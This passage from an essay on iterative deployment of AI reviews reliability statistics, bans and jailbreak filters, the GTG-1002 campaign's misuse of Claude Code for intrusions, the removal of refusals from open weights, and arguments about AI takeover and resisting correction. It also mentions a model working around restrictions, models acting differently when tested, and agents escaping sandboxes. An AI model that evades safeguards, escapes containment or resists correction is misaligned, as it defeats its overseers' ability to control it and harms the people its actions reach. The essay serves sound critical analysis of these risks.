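A repair can also introduce a new fault. Bishop and Bloomfield think this makes little difference in the long run, because continued use will expose the new fault too. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried, because there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and the only way to trust a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that some large programs reach a stage where a further repair is as likely to make things worse as better. The two views are compatible, since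 one concerns the average after very long use and the other concerns the period just after a repair. A chatbot company usually has to decide in that early period whether to go on, so it has to measure how well its safeguards actually hold.

Failures that nobody notices weaken the bound in a similar way. Suppose the company notices only a fraction q of failures. A fault then survives t uses with probability e^(−qλt), and the same four steps give a bound of N/(q × e × t). If the company notices one failure in a hundred, the example's 37 per million becomes 3,700 per million. When a model marks down job applicants for their names, the developer's q may be close to zero, and then even heavy use is unlikely to reveal the fault. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, because failures the company overlooks are missing from its record.

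Attackers break the assumption that the rates stay fixed. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for changes in how people use a program. When users move to a part that nobody has used before, the time in use for that part starts at zero, and the bound holds again once they have covered everything. But attackers deliberately look for the remaining faults and tell each other what they find. A trick that ordinary users would stumble on once in a billion uses can become common within an afternoon, so a long clean record among ordinary users is very weak evidence about attackers. An attack also exposes a hidden fault sooner, which helps if the company notices the attack and the harm is small.

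When a developer releases a new model, it has to rebuild at least part of its record of safe use. Littlewood and Strigini consider how far a developer's past successes should raise confidence in its next product. For someone who starts out knowing nothing, n successes in n attempts give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. If a company has released five safe models, the probability that the sixth is safe would be 6/7, which leaves about a 14% chance that it is not. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and engineers have no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making small changes to a trusted design, which does help, but they do not think this can establish very high reliability for complex software.

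The bound also gives every failure the same weight. The loop can remove a fault only after it has caused at least one failure, so removing 100 faults requires at least 100 failures. That may be acceptable when the fault is that a chatbot flatters people, but even one failure is too many if it could kill thousands. Whether AI systems have faults of that kind is disputed.

### Failures that must almost never happen

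For a failure that severe, a developer would need to show before release that the rate is extremely low. Aircraft engineers have long had this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

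Fixing bugs along the way doesn't save nearly enough time. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took data from a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. They extended the trend to the reliability an aircraft needs and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each further improvement depends on finding a rarer bug.

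Littlewood and Strigini saw the same thing in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

AI companies can gather evidence from use faster than aircraft makers could. If the assumptions of the 3/n rule held, a service with a billion uses a day could claim a failure rate of at most three in a billion after one day without failures. But the company gets this evidence only by exposing the public to the risk it is trying to measure. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software in general, arguing that even if engineers achieved very high reliability, they wouldn't know it until people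 had used the product for a very long time. A good record can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Littlewood and Strigini still held to the main message of their original paper when they looked back on it two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt then moved to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results was right. A company that uses one model to grade millions of another model's answers has the same problem.

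They also objected to readers who thought the paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove about software. What a developer can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and they wanted engineers to design systems with that evidence in mind. This seems right, and it means the impossibility results are less general than people sometimes suggest. The results rule out very strong claims based on test records alone, but they leave room for modest claims or other kinds of evidence.

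### Counting near misses

Self-driving cars are a good test of these ideas because people have counted road deaths for decades. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that. This is the 3/n rule with miles in place of uses. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

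Driverless cars will not be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate a death rate at that level to within 20%. It would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's mileage figures, and others in the field, for using the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism hardly affects these two results, because the first does not use the bell curve and the second involves 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

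A better reply is to count crashes, which are more frequent than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), in a message with the same title, added that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

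Bishop's argument is the basis for learning from near misses in general. The rate of disasters equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a disaster. If that chance is known and stable, a developer can learn about disasters without having one. AI developers have near misses too, such as the command that timed out before it could stop every process that OpenAI's long-running model could reach. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues measure also describe near misses, since they show how close a refused request came to succeeding.

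This only partly solves the problem of severe faults, because the second number in the multiplication, the ratio of severe incidents to minor ones, is unknown for AI. RAND's figures imply about one death for every 174 reported crashes, but nobody can calculate a comparable ratio for AI catastrophes that have never happened. A catastrophe might also have a different cause from the small incidents before it, in which case fixing what caused those incidents would do little to prevent it.

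The robotaxi operator Waymo shows how much a crash count can prove under good conditions. By the end of 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver. Its data imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 38 for human drivers over the same distance. Crashes with any injury were 82% below the human benchmark. These are the company's own comparisons, but outsiders can check them, partly because the US road safety regulator requires operators to report their crashes. Even if there had been no deaths, the mileage would be too low to support a conclusion about deaths alone, for which RAND's threshold is 275 million miles.

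Waymo adds up miles from many versions of its software, since dividing them by version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. It decides whether a new version is safe enough to release by evaluating that version separately, not by using the combined total. This decision relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step. Waymo later uses the record from the road to check whether this process led to the right decision.

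## Whether fixes made after release hold

Many repairs to AI models, unlike repairs to Waymo's software, have to withstand people trying to undo them. These faults matter only when someone exploits them, and whoever did so last time may try again. The N/(e × t) bound assumes that a fault is gone once the company has corrected it. This is nearly true when a company withdraws a bad update of its own. It is less true of filters, though they have become much harder to get around. Bans mostly delay the people they target, and once a company has published a model's parameters, it cannot repair other people's copies.

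### Closing accounts

To ban a group of attackers, a company's investigators have to notice suspicious use, work out which accounts belong together and close them. They then train their detection systems on the pattern. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone between March 2025 and March 2026, and used what it learned from them to update its classifiers.

Anthropic's best-known case is GTG-1002, its label for a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group was using Claude Code to break into computer networks, and the model was doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

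By then the group had targeted about 30 organizations and broken into a handful. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude had downloaded account data, sorted it by sensitivity and created a hidden user account in the victim's network for later access. Closing the group's Claude accounts would not remove that hidden account, and Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

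Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. It acknowledges that the group stayed hidden long enough to launch its attacks. The operators had presented the work as defensive testing and split it into tasks that each looked legitimate. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them, and a more patient group might have avoided detection for longer.

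Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems for earlier detection. Ten months later, it reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. These changes did not stop others from doing the same thing with Claude. This doesn't prove that the new classifiers failed, because the report covers only operations that Anthropic caught, and several of the groups used attack software that anyone can download.

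Another hopeful sign in the same report is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may be working, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or Anthropic may have missed some malicious activity.

Attackers can also get around bans by using somebody else's account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used a key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. In both cases the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. A company can cancel a stolen key quickly, but only after somebody notices that it has been stolen.

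### Operations that outlast a ban

Influence operations often run for a long time before a company announces a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), dated 25 August, describes banning accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts. Fortune (2026) checked archived copies of the institute's website and found nothing published before October 2025, about ten months before OpenAI's report.

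On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced a ban on an Iranian operation that had invented seven journalists. The operation had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets since July 2025, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The time between those dates is an imperfect measure of how fast OpenAI acts, because the operators may have started using ChatGPT well after July 2025 and OpenAI may have closed the accounts some time before the announcement.

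The same announcement covered a Russian operation in Latin America, the first OpenAI had rated at the second-highest level of an impact scale. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

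The operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of the work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Losing their accounts probably slowed the paperwork and left the rest of the operation intact. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, pointed out to KJZZ that the paperwork had also helped to expose them. A ban therefore has a drawback for the company, which can no longer watch what the operators are doing.

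A model's refusal can hold but prevent very little if the user can proceed without the model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the user's later reports suggest the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on the operation's own machines.

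Some operators return after being exposed. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News". A year later, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned more of the operation's accounts. This time the operators were also using other companies' tools to make videos.

Even a temporary ban can be worthwhile. OpenAI thinks one romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, was defrauding hundreds of people a month before OpenAI closed the accounts, although it could not verify the scammers' figures. If that is right, a ban that holds for only a month still spares hundreds of people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in a later Cambodian case, OpenAI closed the existing accounts and also blocked new registrations.

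Bans are harder to credit when an operation was already failing. Anthropic removed an account that it traced to a French advertising agency, which had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. The company says it acted early, before the network had built a real audience. But the agency had registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers action taken from December onwards, so the network had had months to find readers, and most of its articles had attracted almost none.

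### Filters under repeated attack

A filter has an advantage over a ban because it doesn't depend on who is asking. It is usually a classifier that checks a request, or the model's answer, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Attackers respond by looking for wording the filter doesn't catch, and the company then has to retrain it.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how well such retraining can work. They took one example of each known way to get around a model's refusals, had a language model write many variations on it, and trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15. This supports the repair premise, because one repair can deal with many rewordings at once. However, a repair protects best against attacks like those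 the company has already seen.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to try to get past them, and four of 339 participants got through all eight levels within a week. In January 2026, it announced a stronger version that needs less computing power. Testers found one serious weakness in that version in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

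Outside tests show a similar improvement. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the newer model's. Seven hours of work will put off most casual users, but a professional could do it in a day, and the experts still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

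OpenAI reports that in its own more recent tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has done even better at stopping people from extracting its models' private reasoning, which competitors can use to train copies. One kind of attack succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. The attacks adapted to the system's responses, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), so the test was harder than a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI says it is adding some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra.

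How much protection these percentages represent depends on how many times an attacker can try. If a filter blocks each attempt independently with probability r, at least one of k attempts gets through with probability 1 − r^k.

| Attempts | Filter blocks 59% | Filter blocks 91.5% | Filter blocks 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% | 2% |
| 100 | Almost certain | 99.99% | 18% |

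Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each failure, which makes the table too optimistic, but the filter may block some requests every time. The table also leaves out the company's best response, closing the account of anyone who keeps trying. Suppose a filter blocks 91.5% of attempts and each blocked attempt has a one-in-five chance of triggering a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is then 0.085/(0.085 + 0.915 × 0.2), or about 32%. With three accounts, it rises to 68%. Filters and bans are therefore much stronger together than either is alone, but stolen keys weaken the combination by giving attackers fresh accounts.

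Filters also have trouble with attacks made up of innocent-looking parts. GTG-1002 divided its work this way, and a classifier that checks one request at a time may find nothing to block. OpenAI says its safeguards now handle context across conversations better. That should help if the whole attack passes through one company's systems.

### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and began rolling it back four days later. No attacker was involved, and the response was about as good as the deployment feedback loop gets for a product of that size.

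The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had the earlier version and ran the model on its own servers. OpenAI did not need to understand the fault to remove it. Rolling back would not have fixed a fault that the earlier version shared, and it could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

The feedback loop had also helped to cause the fault, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up clicks to the model's training. During training, a model's answers receive scores called rewards, and high-scoring answers become more likely. According to OpenAI, the reward based on users' clicks weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company had learned from user feedback, as the argument for iterative deployment recommends, but doing so had helped make the model more flattering.

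OpenAI could at least find and remove this signal, because its own staff had added it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal that comes from users instead. People post the answers they like on the web and discard the rest. Developers later train new models on text from the web, so users' choices shape those models without anyone at the company deciding that they should.

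The researchers imitated this process with a small open-weight model and three kinds of planning puzzle. In one, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks. They gave it 1,000 puzzles of each kind, used a program to pick out the correct solutions, and trained the next generation of the model on those. If a puzzle had several correct solutions, they kept the shortest. After five generations, the number of puzzles solved had risen by 196% for two of the kinds and by 401% for the third.

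They also proved that this kind of selection is a form of reinforcement learning, or training with rewards. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts a model in the direction of the sum of R × ∇log π(y|x) over all its answers. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, ∇log π(y|x) is the change that would make that answer more likely, and R is the reward. If R is 1 for every answer that users keep and 0 for every answer that they discard, only the kept answers contribute to the sum. The sum of ∇log π(y|x) over those answers is also the direction in which ordinary training on them would move the model. Answers from earlier generations need an extra weight because a different model produced them, but the result is otherwise the same.

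The hidden reward for puzzles is correctness, so the model gets better, but the hidden reward for conversation could be almost anything. If people are more likely to post confident answers than cautious ones, later models will learn to be confident whether or not it is justified. Corrêa and colleagues worry that such a reward could work against a model's safety training. Their experiments do not test this, since they measured only planning and used a program in place of real users. The GPT-4o episode makes the worry more credible, because a reward based on users' reactions weakened another reward that had been restraining the model.

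### A slow and partial repair

Some faults take weeks to repair even when they are easy to see. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, a feature for editing pictures that other people had posted. Users started asking it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

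On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies on the network. Subscribers could still make the same requests, and other people could still use the tools for free elsewhere, including in Grok's own app. The restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but did not change what the feature did.

On 14 January, X announced a fuller fix, saying it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. But in early February, Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualized images in many of its journalists' tests, including when they told it that the people in the pictures had not consented.

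Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 and 11 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X made the fuller repair two days later. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. X was also facing a great deal of public anger, so the dates don't prove that regulators forced the change, but they make it hard to use the case as an example of a company repairing its product without outside pressure.

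X controlled Grok as fully as OpenAI controlled GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it could have switched off the editing feature on the first day while it worked on a better solution. A company with that much control can fix a problem quickly, but it still has to choose to do so.

### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can release a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and people who want to misuse the old version have the most reason to keep it. Users can also remove the model's refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did so with Meta's Llama 2-Chat, including its largest version, for less than $200.

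Open-weight models also limit the value of safeguards on closed ones, because a filter on a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on its index of general capabilities. That estimate averages over many skills, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Even so, if a company spends half a year perfecting a filter, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model instead by the time it is finished.

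Copying can shorten the delay. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers or reasoning. OpenAI warns that the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over such attempts. It attributes some of these attempts to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot AI. Both companies have published open-weight models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its work, though its warning may still be right.

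Hiding a model's reasoning may slow this down a little. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on programming and defensive security tasks, one with a teacher model's exact reasoning and one with only the summaries that ordinary users see. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, OKDIARIO reports, it was ahead only when both students had the most computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better when they had less. Someone determined to copy a model could apparently make up much of the difference.

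Mark Zuckerberg defended open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), arguing that they should be safer because many people can inspect them, and that it is dangerous for a few companies to hold all the power. Inspection clearly helps research. Corrêa and colleagues could study how users' choices shape later models because Alibaba had published the parameters of the model they retrained.

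Open weights also protect users from bad updates. A company that controls everyone's model can make it worse for all of them at once, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer keeps the old version until they choose to replace it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. They reviewed studies of misuse and found that most had not shown any added harm. This objection was strong when the safeguards on closed models were easy to get round, because an attacker gained little by switching to an open one. It gets weaker as those safeguards improve. If getting past a closed model's safeguards once took 10 minutes and now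 takes seven hours, an unfiltered open model with the same abilities saves an attacker those seven hours.

Developers can still build some safeguards into an open-weight model before they publish it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology from their models' training data. Up to 10,000 steps of later training designed to teach the models this material failed to do so, and the models did no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. The models were also small by 2025 standards, and the method requires developers to decide what to leave out before anyone has used the model.

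## Whether lessons carry over, and harms that cannot be undone

A developer that removes dangerous text from a model's training data has to know in advance what will be dangerous, and its main guide is experience with earlier models. The carry-over premise is that this experience is a good guide and that the harm done while gaining it is tolerable. Either claim could be true without the other, since a developer might learn a great deal from an accident that does intolerable harm.

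### OpenAI's two worlds

In March 2025 OpenAI explained why it believes the first claim. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive at a single moment. In that "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for the moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

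The rest of the statement is more guarded. OpenAI wrote that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that the risks of some future models might outweigh their benefits. In that case it might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the AI had developed. These are sensible exceptions, but OpenAI would decide for itself when they apply.

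In the same statement, OpenAI called models that reason at length before answering a "new paradigm". If lessons from one paradigm are not definitive for another, this shift should make the company less confident.

Even smooth progress in ability would not guarantee that lessons carry over, because a safeguard can still fail abruptly. For example, OpenAI's checks on single actions stopped being enough once its long-running model began to work around restrictions.

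Other lessons have lasted well. The old public chats that Sheahan and Carroll used were still a fair guide to how recent models misbehave in ordinary conversation, though not to how agents misbehave. Lessons therefore seem to carry over well within a kind of use, but unreliably when developers move to a new kind.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI's example of outsized caution was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before its output turned to gibberish. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions,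 from 124 million parameters to the full 1.5 billion, and the widespread misuse it had feared did not occur.

Miles Brundage, who took part in the decisions about GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to this use of the example. He said the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He added that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried more that the company was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", which he called a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems.

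OpenAI seems to have softened the passage at some point. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critique of the statement by the blogger thezvi, quotes a version that calls the company's caution "disproportionate" to GPT-2's apparent power. The later version calls it "outsized" and adds that OpenAI withheld the model only "initially".

Brundage has the stronger argument about the history. The harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew the outcome in advance and the purpose of going slowly was to find out. thezvi makes this point too, and adds that OpenAI could still turn the model off. That was true only of the versions it had not yet published, because anyone who had downloaded a smaller version could keep it.

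According to the same critique, iterative deployment is acceptable for current models if developers also use it to work out when to stop. A developer that waits for visible harm may stop too late. If a harm doubles every four months and an effective response takes a year, the harm will be eight times as large by the time the response works.

Releasing a model can also leave developers less time to apply what they learn. thezvi argues that the main effect of ChatGPT's release was to draw a rush of money and interest into language models. OpenAI treats that release as a learning opportunity, and it was one, but it also gave rivals a reason to hurry.

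Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ only slightly from earlier ones. Small changes make it easier to find the cause of a fault and reverse an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A developer that changes its training method, product and users all at once may not know which change to undo. Even small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed as a whole.

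Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". If use reveals failures that tests miss, some exposure of this kind is unavoidable, because somebody has to encounter the failure first. His objection is therefore much stronger when a model could help someone make a weapon than when a chatbot flatters its users.

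### Jet engines

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of AMI Labs, thinks developers will make AI safe the way engineers made jet engines safe. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he compared fears of a sudden AI takeover to a plan to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, which he argued nobody would do. He said airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning by experts, while outsiders could easily imagine hundreds of ways for an engine to explode. A forum post, *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, quotes him describing "a process of iterative refinement" in which getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as happened with cars and planes.

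LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He also said that a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI advances gradually and in several fields at once (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He maintained that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is partly true, but testers still find ways around such training.

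The history of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, partly supports him. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets, engineers modified them to address the most likely causes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. The British authorities then withdrew the aircraft's certificate to fly. Engineers found that the cause was metal fatigue by putting a fuselage in a tank of water and raising and lowering the pressure until the metal cracked. This finding made later aircraft safer, but the first modifications, which engineers made before they knew the cause, had not fixed the fault.

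TIME added an editor's note to LeCun's remarks, saying that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. Societies accepted those deaths partly because the harm from each crash was limited to one aircraft and whoever was beneath it. Investigators could also rely on metal behaving the same way in a test tank as in the air, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. LeCun's latest version of the comparison includes "proper safety standards", which public authorities enforce for jets, so it doesn't support leaving safety to the manufacturer.

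Much of what OpenAI has learned from ChatGPT may also not apply to future AI systems if they work very differently. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, LeCun argued that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He puts his hopes in "world models", which predict how their surroundings will change after an action. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika (2026), he said that a few conceptual breakthroughs must come first. If he is right, the AI systems that matter most will differ greatly from today's chatbots.

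He proposes building fixed objectives into those systems so that they could not produce an output that broke the rules while carrying out a task. He told TIME that writing such rules is somewhat like writing laws for people, but he also said that researchers had not begun to solve the engineering problem because they had no good design for a superintelligent system. He is arguing that there will be time to learn once a design exists. This gives little support to OpenAI's claim that developers are already learning what they need from the models they have.

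### When there may be no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the comparison with ordinary engineering. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers would have to get one decisive step right the first time.

1. Developers can correct a system only while they are able to stop it or change it.
2. A system with goals that conflict with theirs has a reason to resist correction, because correction would keep it from reaching those goals.
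3. A weak system that resists will fail, and its developers can learn from the attempt. A system able to overpower them will succeed.
4. Everything developers know about safety before that point comes from systems that could not have succeeded.
5. The first system that could succeed is therefore also the first real test of their methods, and if the methods fail, nobody will be in a position to improve them.

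Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they cannot reach it to replace a part after launch. They have lost probes to mistakes that would have been easy to fix on Earth.

LeCun told TIME that people like Yudkowsky imagine a slightly faulty superintelligence taking over as soon as someone turns it on. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on AI improving quickly, although that would make the problem worse. If AI improves a little each month and eventually becomes able to overpower its makers, there will still be a first month in which it can. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect developers to test their systems, but they doubt that tests can reproduce a situation in which a system is really able to overpower its makers.

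LeCun has a better reply to the second step. He argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies and doesn't come with intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent but mostly solitary, and they have no such desire. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system could try to gain power without desiring it for its own sake, because people might otherwise switch it off before it achieves its goal. LeCun's fixed objectives would solve this problem if they worked, but nobody has shown that they would work in such a capable system.

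The two sides disagree on one premise, that systems too weak to do irreparable harm will fail in the same ways as systems strong enough to do it. If that is true, developers can find the dangerous faults early, while the harm is still tolerable. Otherwise, they may fix every fault they see and still face a new one that first appears when the harm can no longer be undone.

There is no direct evidence on whether lessons carry over, because nobody has built a system that could overpower its makers. The indirect evidence is mixed. LeCun can point out that misaligned behaviour has so far shown up in systems that people were able to stop, and that it gave developers something to work on. He has "zero concerns" about the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says the agents did what they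 had been asked to do in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In Seoul he said that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

He may well be right that the incidents were "totally preventable", but a leading company with good reasons to prevent them did not. That is worrying if a single later failure would cause harm that cannot be undone. Models' growing ability to recognize tests also counts against the premise, since it lets a system behave differently when failure would do little harm. OpenAI believes that developers can use increasingly intelligent models to align still more intelligent ones, but describes this as "not yet proven".

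On balance, the record gives good reason to expect some warnings before a system becomes that dangerous, but much less reason to think that the fixes made after each warning would keep working once the system could defeat them.

Even a small risk of this kind adds up over many releases. If each new frontier model had a 1% chance of causing a failure that nobody can undo, the chance of at least one such failure over 20 models would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Developers can lower the 1% only if the lesser failures they learn from are related to the irreversible one. The 1% is illustrative, and LeCun would put the figure for current systems at zero. But he conceded to TIME that for people who believe the risk is existential, weighing it against benefits "is not a trade-off". So the two sides disagree mainly about whether such a failure is possible and how much warning there would be. They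 agree that if it is possible, learning from it is not an option.

LeCun has also argued that if nobody finds a way to make such systems safe, developers won't deploy them. This assumes that they would recognize the danger in time, and that a system is harmless until they release it.

### The comparison with medicines

Drug companies must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagined a company announcing what Altman called "gradual iterative deployment" for a drug with known safety problems. He wrote that nobody would take such a company seriously. He wanted AI developers to meet the same burden of proof as drug companies and to test their products first on informed volunteers in controlled experiments.

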